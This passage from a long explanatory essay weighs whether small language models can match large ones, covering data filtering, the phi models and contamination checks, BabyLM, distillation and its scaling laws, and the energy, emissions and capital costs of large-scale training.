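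The best text to train on also depends on the test. Penedo and colleagues found that a stricter threshold raised scores on exam questions but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. Models trained on the openly licensed text were also weak on this kind of test. A filter that prefers pages resembling school lessons will produce a model that does well on MMLU, which consists of exams.

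A filter can also change how often each source appears instead of discarding pages. A method called DoReMi uses a model with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for one with 8 billion. Chen and Varoquaux report that the larger model then gained 6.5 points of accuracy and reached its previous level 2.6 times faster. Gains like this are not a reason to keep models small, because a laboratory that finds a better filter can use it on its biggest model. The DataComp-LM organisers found that text which worked well for small models usually worked well for larger ones too.

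### Textbooks written by a model

Microsoft's phi models went furthest in training on little text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most code on the web is poor teaching material because it is full of configuration and depends on other files. They used GPT-4 to rate the educational value of a sample of code, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select 6 billion tokens. They added another billion tokens of textbook passages written by GPT-3.5. They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about seven passes through this text, then on 180 million tokens of short Python exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

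Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, solved 33.6%. In a smaller experiment, a 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12%. With filtered code it reached 18% after far less training, and adding the synthetic textbooks brought it to 20%, so filtering helped more than the textbooks did. The exercises helped more than either, taking the full-sized phi-1 from 29% to 51%.

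Later phi models covered general knowledge and reasoning. The compute figures here come from the 6ND rule.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute, as a share of GPT-3's | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion | 0.1% | code only |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 0.4% | 37.6 |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 7% | 56.3 |
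| phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 24% | 68.8 |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 260% | 84.8 |

Phi-2 beat GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU with a fourteenth of the compute, which would have surprised both sides of the debate in 2020. But Microsoft, the leading advocate of data quality over quantity, also scaled up its Phi models. Over 18 months, it increased their training tokens about 200-fold and their compute about 2,000-fold.

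Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on MATH (80.4 against 74.6) and on a set of graduate science questions, although GPT-4o had helped write Phi-4's training text. In April 2025 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained further on long worked solutions from another OpenAI model, o3-mini. It scored 63% on that year's AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. These results raise the question of how much the small models gained from distillation, which is training on the output of larger models.

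### Had the phi models seen the tests?

Many researchers didn't believe the scores. In September 2023 Rylan Schaeffer published a parody, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, about a million-parameter model that scores perfectly because its "high quality" training text consists of the tests. The serious worry is that GPT-3.5 may have memorised public test questions and reproduced close variants of them when asked for exercises, which a search for exact copies could miss.

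To test whether phi-1 had succeeded by copying, Gunasekar and colleagues deleted every exercise that even loosely resembled a HumanEval problem, over 40% of the total, and trained the model again. It still solved about 45% of HumanEval, more than StarCoder. Copying therefore probably doesn't explain most of its success, but the remaining exercises were still short Python functions with a description at the top, the same format as HumanEval. On 50 unusual new problems, with GPT-4 grading the answers for understanding, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. These scores use a different scale from HumanEval's and aren't directly comparable, but phi-1's wide lead over StarCoder had practically disappeared.

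The best-known independent check is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI. They paid people to write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, in the same style and difficulty as GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. The writers had no help from language models. A model that had really learned the arithmetic should do equally well on both sets. In the first version of the paper, some models scored up to 13 points lower on GSM1k (8 in a later version), and the phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

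Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word also tended to lose more points, which suggests some memorisation, but the correlation was moderate. Developers can also overfit without any leak, for instance by choosing whichever training text gives the best GSM8K score. Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but still solved over 68% of problems it can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues noted that this was similar to the results of some models many times its size. So phi had real ability, though the public scores exaggerated it.

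For phi-4, Microsoft improved its search for test questions that had leaked into the training data. It also tested the model on the American AMC mathematics contests of November 2024, which took place after the team had finished collecting data. Phi-4 averaged 91.8 points out of 150, ahead of GPT-4o. This is good evidence against the charge of contamination, at least in mathematics.

The criticism that these models are narrow is harder to answer, and Microsoft partly concedes it in the phi reports. The phi-3 report says the model is too small to store many facts. Phi-4 got only 3% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, where GPT-4o got 39%. Its score was low partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, but even before that training it answered only about 7% correctly. It was also weak at following detailed formatting instructions.

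### What can a model learn from 100 million words?

The phi models were trained on too much text for anyone to check. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One person could read 100 million words in a little over three years of full-time work, and GPT-3 processed about 2,000 times as much. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

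The best entries do very well on grammar. BLiMP tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The first winner scored about 85% on it, roughly the same as Llama 2 70B, which was trained on two trillion tokens. The winner also had a higher average score than Llama 2 across the competition's tests, after both had received extra training on some of them.

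The second winner, a hybrid that learned both to continue text and to fill gaps in it, did only slightly better than guessing on a test of world knowledge. It scored about 58% on EWoK, which asks simple questions about things like space, materials and social life, and where guessing gives 50%. This isn't surprising, as 100 million words can't mention very much. The competition also doesn't ask entrants to build an assistant. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams, the two best systems were of the BERT type, which reads text well but isn't made for writing it.

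Scale mattered even in BabyLM, where every entry had the same limit on words. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average score. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and none that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the best that learned from text alone. BabyLM supports the critics on efficiency, because better designs can get much more out of a dataset that people could inspect. But its results support replacing large models only for grammar and some classification tasks.

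### Small open models in late 2026

By the standards of the original dispute, small models have done extremely well. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters scores 83.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, which was 31 times larger, and 86.4% for the original GPT-4. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scores higher than GPT-4. The tests weren't run in exactly the same way, and MMLU has been public for so long that some of its questions have surely leaked into training data. Chen and Varoquaux counted monthly downloads in September 2026 and found that smaller models remained highly popular. Small models trained for a specific task can also beat general models many times their size. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) describes an extreme case, a 37.5-million-parameter model that analyses loads on beams and is useless for anything else.

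The benefit of extra size depends on the task. OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion come from the same developer and have similar training recipes. When Xu and colleagues let both reason at length, the larger model scored only 2 points higher on MATH-500 (88.2 against 86.2) and 6 points higher on the 2024 AIME, but almost 9 points higher on MMLU. Mathematical technique seems to fit into a few billion parameters more easily than general knowledge does.

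Li's test of 93 models showed that size matters most for obscure facts, and curation has not yet changed this. Each fact a model stores uses some of its capacity, and a filter that removes dull pages also removes the only mention of many small towns and minor officials. A small model can look facts up instead if it has a search tool and uses it well.

The other weakness is long tasks, in which a model has to use tools and act for many steps without help. Damiano Binaghi, whose company Artificialy builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that even version 1.5 was behind other open models at this. On a standard test of calling outside software correctly, Xu and colleagues measured 48% for their small model and 56% for their large one. In one of their experiments, about a quarter of the small model's chains of reasoning fell into repetition and never reached an answer. Such mistakes do little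 harm in a single reply, because the user can ask again, but they compound over a long task, as janus's arithmetic about 100-step problems showed in 2021. A small model that looks nearly as good as a frontier model on an exam can therefore be much worse at long tasks.

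## Do distilled models show that large ones were unnecessary?

A distilled model is a small model trained to do what a large one does, so the large one has to be built first. The critics of 2021 could have argued that distillation showed large models were unnecessary, but they didn't. Bender and colleagues mentioned compressed models such as DistilBERT, which kept most of BERT's performance and sometimes exceeded it. They added that such models still relied on large amounts of data, and on a lot of processing and storage to hold the original model and shrink it.

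### How does a student learn from a teacher?

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, while distillation uses the teacher's whole list of probabilities, including those of the wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good image model will hardly ever mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The ratios between these small probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned about which things are alike. The probabilities are often too small to affect the student's training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to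 make them larger.

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and there are only three possible next words:

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Untrained student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| sofa | 4 | 12% | 26% | 47% |
| carburettor | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 6% |

Training then goes as follows:

1. The teacher and the student read the same text and score every possible next word.
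2. The program converts both sets of scores into probabilities at the same raised temperature.
3. It calculates the student's loss, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. Here the loss is 0.83. It would be 0.71 if the student matched the teacher exactly.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss, which in this case makes "mat" more likely and the other two words less likely.
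5. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

If the text continued with "mat", ordinary training would push "sofa" towards zero. The teacher's list stops the student at 26%, so the student learns from one sentence that cats also sit on sofas. Developers often combine the two kinds of training:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,T^2\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The factor T² is needed because a higher temperature weakens the teacher's influence on the parameters.

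In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, while its teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. Once they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

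Much of what people now call distillation is simpler, with the student training on text that the teacher has written as it would on any other text. In the example, the teacher would write "sofa" about one time in eight, so the student would need many samples to learn what the list of probabilities shows at once. But this method works through an ordinary chat service, which doesn't reveal the probabilities. The teacher can also write things that are rare on the web, such as long worked solutions or the textbook passages that Microsoft used for its phi models.

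### DistilBERT

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a student model on its teacher's full list of probabilities. The teacher was the smaller of the two original BERT models, with 110 million parameters. Removing half its layers left a student with 66 million. The student averaged 77.0 on the GLUE tests of English, against the teacher's 79.5, and ran about 60% faster. The drop was larger on RTE, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with the score falling from 69.3 to 59.9.

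Training DistilBERT took eight graphics processors about 90 hours. RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, had taken 1,024 similar processors a full day, or 34 times as much processor time. But DistilBERT needed so little computing partly because BERT already existed. DistilBERT was trained on the same text as BERT and started with parameters copied from every second layer of BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, its average score on the GLUE benchmark fell by 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 points when they left BERT's output probabilities out of the training.

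### What did models learn from ChatGPT's answers?

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The models looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated some 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

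Factual tests gave a different result. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions:

| Model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

General imitation of ChatGPT made the models less accurate about facts, but they picked up its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who didn't check the facts could easily mistake this style for knowledge.

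Targeted imitation worked much better. The larger model closed more than half the gap, though part of the gain may come from learning the format, since ChatGPT wrote the 6,000 examples in the style of the test. Schick and Schütze had likewise found in 2020 that a small model can come close to a large one on a task chosen in advance.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers needed better base models, either larger or pretrained on better data. Their experiments varied only the size, so the results don't show which of the two is the better use of resources. Their imitation datasets were also thousands of times smaller than the trillion tokens used to pretrain LLaMA, and they said that matching ChatGPT broadly might take a dataset closer to that scale. "False promise" therefore fairly describes small-scale imitation but is too strong for distillation in general, as results over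 the next two years showed.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known success came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used it to generate 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families on those examples, with no reinforcement learning.

These are percentages for a single attempt at AIME, the school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

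| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | secret | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |

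A model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics by a wide margin, though it did far worse on science questions, which also require knowledge. In 2020 hardly anybody on either side of the debate would have expected a model that small to solve any AIME problems. These results show that a small network can hold a lot of mathematical skill.

The most useful comparison for judging whether distilled models depend on large ones is between two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained from the same base model. One learned from R1's written solutions, and the other went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher model. The distilled model did better on every test, by 25 points on AIME. It also cost much less to make, if the cost of R1 is excluded. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further progress may still require more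 powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that predates the first reasoning models, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. It also scored 18.1% on the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's release. So a small model can learn to reason without a large reasoning model to copy, but the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored more than twice as high.

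*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. It tested which problems a model can solve at all when given many attempts. It found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved only problems their base models could already solve, while distillation added ways of reasoning that the base lacked. The distillation finding comes from a single 7-billion-parameter student. The results also describe the methods of early 2025, so I wouldn't treat them as showing a permanent limit on reinforcement learning.

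### Who pays for the teacher?

DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the largest cost. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, included it. Working mainly at Apple, they trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the teacher's full probabilities. The total compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher on the student's text, and of training the teacher.

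For example, a student with 1 billion parameters might be trained on 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 140 billion tokens. Training the student alone takes 6 × 10^20 operations. Running the teacher adds 1.4 × 10^21, and training it adds another 5.9 × 10^21. In total, distillation takes 13 times as many operations as training the student alone.

Whether this is worth it depends on what else the teacher is for:

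- If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training, up to a certain amount of text or compute. That limit rises with the size of the student.
- If a developer wants only one small model and has to train the teacher too, ordinary training is always at least as good for the same total compute.
- If the teacher will have many students, or is itself a product, distillation can be the cheaper option.

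A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point the student can no longer imitate the teacher, and the student's loss rises. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute involved, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, so this kind of distillation gives developers no reason to build a giant model just to teach small ones.

They also found that, with enough text, ordinary training brings a network of a given size to a loss at least as low as distillation does. This is the best evidence for the view that small models sufficed all along, because it implies that a developer willing to train for longer could do without the teacher. But the finding applies to predicting English web text. The web doesn't contain 800,000 solutions like those R1 wrote, so a developer without R1 would have had to create that material some other way.

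### How fast do small models catch up?

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers fit into each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. The "density" is that size divided by the model's real size:

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{effective}}}{N_{\text{actual}}}$$

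A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later figure of 3.5 months, for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, a model needs about an eleventh of the parameters to match the best open model of a year earlier.

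This is weaker support for small models than it seems, because the measure counts parameters, not compute. The reference models are assumed to train on a trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more and better data. They also found that compressed models were usually less dense than the originals. Of the pruned and distilled models they checked, only Google's Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. Distillation therefore can't explain most of the trend, at least up to 2024.

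The trend doesn't extend to facts. Li tested 100 open models with known release dates and found that, for a given size, the share of obscure facts they knew rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would imply 1.29. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store facts that can't be worked out from general principles, such as the year a student contest began. Earlier research suggests that networks store only 2 to 4 bits of such information per parameter. A small distilled model can therefore learn a larger model's methods but can't store all of its facts.

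Another measure of the lag is how long it takes before ordinary people can run a model as good as the best one. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

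Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open models of any size are four months behind the closed ones on average, but most of those open models are far too large for a gaming card. Its scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for smaller ones. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2026, is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, a size that fits on a gaming card if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142 a year earlier, and o3 had scored 147 in April 2025. That suggests a lag of roughly a year, though the margins of error are several points wide and 4-bit storage may reduce performance somewhat.

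Public benchmarks probably make open models in general look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

Small models might catch up with large ones quickly because the large ones were wasteful, or because the small ones could learn from them. A short lag is therefore compatible with both views of distillation.

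### Has anyone built a strong small model without a larger one?

Distilled models show that a small network can hold an ability, but not that a developer could have found the right parameters without a larger model. To test the second claim, someone would need to train a strong small model with no larger model involved in its data, filtering or training. That would rule out synthetic text, model-written solutions and filters like the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which was trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings. It would also rule out most recent web pages, since many now contain text from chatbots.

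By the standards of 2020, developers have already passed this test. Chinchilla beat Gopher and LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, each with far fewer parameters and no teacher. Meta took LLaMA's web pages from archives dated 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and filtered them with simple statistical programs. So GPT-3's scores didn't require 175 billion parameters. The first reading is right about the models the critics were writing about, although LLaMA-13B came almost three years after GPT-3 and needed more text.

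The nearest candidate at GPT-4's level is Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model from January 2025. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Mistral trained it without reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and it scored 81% on MMLU. In Epoch AI's tables it scores 46% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, probably a far larger model. The two have the same rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Mistral hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger model helped filter it or how much chatbot text it contained.

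At the time, models trained with the help of a teacher model scored higher than Mistral Small 3, which had none. The smaller Phi-4, trained partly on GPT-4o's text, scored 57.5% on the same science questions, and the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 62%. On LMArena, however, Mistral Small 3 was slightly ahead of Phi-4, so having a teacher may help less in everyday use than on exams.

Nobody has come close to the 2026 frontier under these conditions. The Comma models, whose developers excluded text written by language models, perform about as well as Llama 2. Qwen2-Math-7B learned to reason without a reasoning model to copy, but only to a modest level. Chen and Varoquaux surveyed the field and concluded that small models generally trail large ones but become competitive with help such as distillation.

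For current abilities, the evidence favours the view that the best small models are partly by-products of large ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers have had little reason to train small models without large ones. A company that wants a good small model will use the best teacher it can get, and Gudibande and colleagues list launching a rival service among the reasons for imitating a proprietary model. A fair test would train a small model on text from before November 2022, using filters trained on people's judgements and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, all on the budget of a modern small model. This would be expensive and would probably produce a worse product than training with a teacher.

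## What did scale cost, and who gained from it?

Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that large language models produced too many emissions and took too much money, and that the wrong people bore the burden. They wrote that training a translation model, including a search for a better design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The search had also used $150,000 of computing to gain 0.1 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human ones.

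### How did 3 tonnes become 284?

Both figures came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They were estimating the cost of a Google project called the Evolved Transformer, which used neural architecture search, meaning that a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. Google had published the number of training steps, 979 million, but not the energy. Strubell and colleagues worked out the rest roughly like this:

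1. One full training run takes 300,000 steps, so the search was equivalent to about 3,263 runs.
2. The larger of the two standard transformers takes 84 hours per run on eight graphics processors and emits 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. Multiplying by 3,263 gives about 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes.
3. For the price in dollars, they used a smaller model that takes 10 hours per run on one of Google's own chips. That came to 32,623 chip-hours, which would cost up to $147,000 to rent.

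The second step was wrong because the search had tried its designs on a small task and scaled up only the best ones, as Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Treating every trial as a full-sized run made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centres were also about five times more efficient than Strubell and colleagues had assumed. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the published figure.

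The dollar figure is more accurate. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, report that the search ran on 200 chips for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours, which is almost exactly the number in the third step. But $147,000 was the top of the range, and the same hours would have cost $44,000 on cheaper machines that the provider can interrupt.

Neither figure is much evidence of the emissions from making models bigger, because the search was for a better design. It found one that matched the larger transformer's accuracy with 37% fewer parameters. Google then used that design for its chatbot Meena, which Patterson and colleagues calculate saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted. The critics' main example of waste was therefore the kind of efficiency research they wanted more of.

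Other people misread the estimate as the emissions from training a single model. MIT Technology Review (2019) did so in a headline that compared the emissions to those of five cars over their lifetimes, although the article itself attributed them to the search. Training the finished design on efficient hardware emits about 2.4 kilograms, according to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022).

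Strubell and colleagues made a reasonable attempt with the information they had, and Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should publish their energy use. The critics were wrong about the search but not about the emissions of the largest models, for which Patterson and colleagues provided a much better example. They used data from OpenAI to estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search.

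### What did later training runs emit?

The Google figures take into account clean energy that the company bought on the same local grid. The BLOOM figures come from *BLOOM* (2022), and the GPT-4 estimate comes from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 619 billion, few active | 24 | 4 |
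| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion, few active | 179 | 59 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 | 96 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 | 25 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |
| GPT-4 | secret | not published | about 15,000 (estimate) |

Parameter count is a poor guide to emissions. Training Meena used more electricity than training the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with over 500 times as many parameters.

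Emissions also depend heavily on where a model is trained. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, and training it used a third of the electricity but emitted less than a twentieth as much carbon dioxide. Its developers trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. *LLaMA* (2023) gives the emissions from BLOOM's electricity supply as 0.057 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with a US average of 0.385. At the US rate, training BLOOM would have emitted about 167 tonnes.

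Even a careful measurement of the final training run can leave out much of the emissions from developing a model. BLOOM's final run caused about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing, and trial runs and testing caused the rest. The total was about 68 tonnes, excluding the manufacture of the machines. Strubell and colleagues had found a more extreme case in their own work, where developing one language system in 2018 took 4,789 training jobs and about 2,000 times as many processor hours as training a single model.

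In 2022 Patterson predicted that the worldwide footprint of training would shrink if developers adopted efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and cleaner grids. He reported that these measures had kept machine learning to 10–15% of Google's energy use for three years. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* found in 2025 that the footprint was still growing. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 27 times Patterson and colleagues' figure for GPT-3. That estimate could easily be wrong, since the same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, around three or four times the published estimates. But even if it is too high by the same factor, GPT-4's footprint would still be several times GPT-3's.

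### Why does the total rise when each query gets cheaper?

Bender and colleagues had pointed out that running a popular model might use far more energy than training it. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) estimated that with 10 million users a day, running a model would overtake training in energy use within a few weeks.

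Each query now uses much less energy. In 2022, Luccioni and two colleagues measured about 4 watt-hours per request on a public BLOOM service. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, but he didn't say how the company had measured it. Neither figure is much help in estimating the energy used by a coding agent that works for hours, and a median doesn't show how much the heaviest requests use.

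OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, ChatGPT would have used 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year. At that rate, it would have taken about a day and a half to use as much electricity as GPT-3's training did.

This is a tiny share of what data centres use. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films. Varoquaux and colleagues quote the agency's earlier forecast of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026, which now looks too high.

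The total is the number of queries, Q, times the energy per query, e, plus the energy for training. Suppose that prices fall in line with energy, and that demand responds to price with a constant elasticity ε:

$$Q \propto e^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad Q \times e \propto e^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Greater efficiency reduces total energy consumption if the elasticity ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.3, for instance, a tenfold cut in energy per query would bring 20 times as many queries, and consumption would double. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox.

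Varoquaux and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, the 2012 image network, which showed that a few graphics processors could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers responded by using far more graphics processors. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) mentions the same effect when discussing DeepSeek's work with less powerful chips, and treats greater use as inevitable once efficiency lowers the price. But a rise in total use doesn't prove that lower prices caused it. People also use AI more because it has become better at useful things, and they might have done so at the old price. Nobody has measured the price elasticity of demand well enough to separate the two causes.

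*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes capping total resource use so that growing use can't cancel out efficiency gains. A cap would work whatever the elasticity of demand, but somebody would have to decide which uses to give up.

### Who can afford a frontier model?

Strubell and colleagues warned in 2019 that expensive computing would shut out university researchers and make the rich richer. Since then, the cost of the largest training runs has grown about a hundredfold. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $490 million. Only a handful of companies and governments could pay that much for a model that might be out of date within a year.

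The data centres cost far more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists their plans for 2026 as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, some of which will pay for things unrelated to AI.

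The companies that sell computing also gain when other developers need more of it. Varoquaux and colleagues cite reports that three cloud companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023, and that startups paid up to 80–90% of their early funding to cloud providers. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, doesn't think it's a coincidence that the industry settled on large-scale AI while cloud companies dominated the laboratories, because those companies can bear costs that smaller rivals can't. This explains why cloud companies might favor scale, but the gains from scale that Kaplan and colleagues measured don't depend on who owns the computers.

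Openly downloadable models offset part of this concentration. Anyone can adapt them, and Epoch AI estimates that the best are only about four months behind the closed models on average. But the largest are expensive to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so holding them in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would cost $720,000 at the top price Varoquaux and colleagues give, $40,000 each, before the rest of the server. Most users would rent the model or choose a smaller one.

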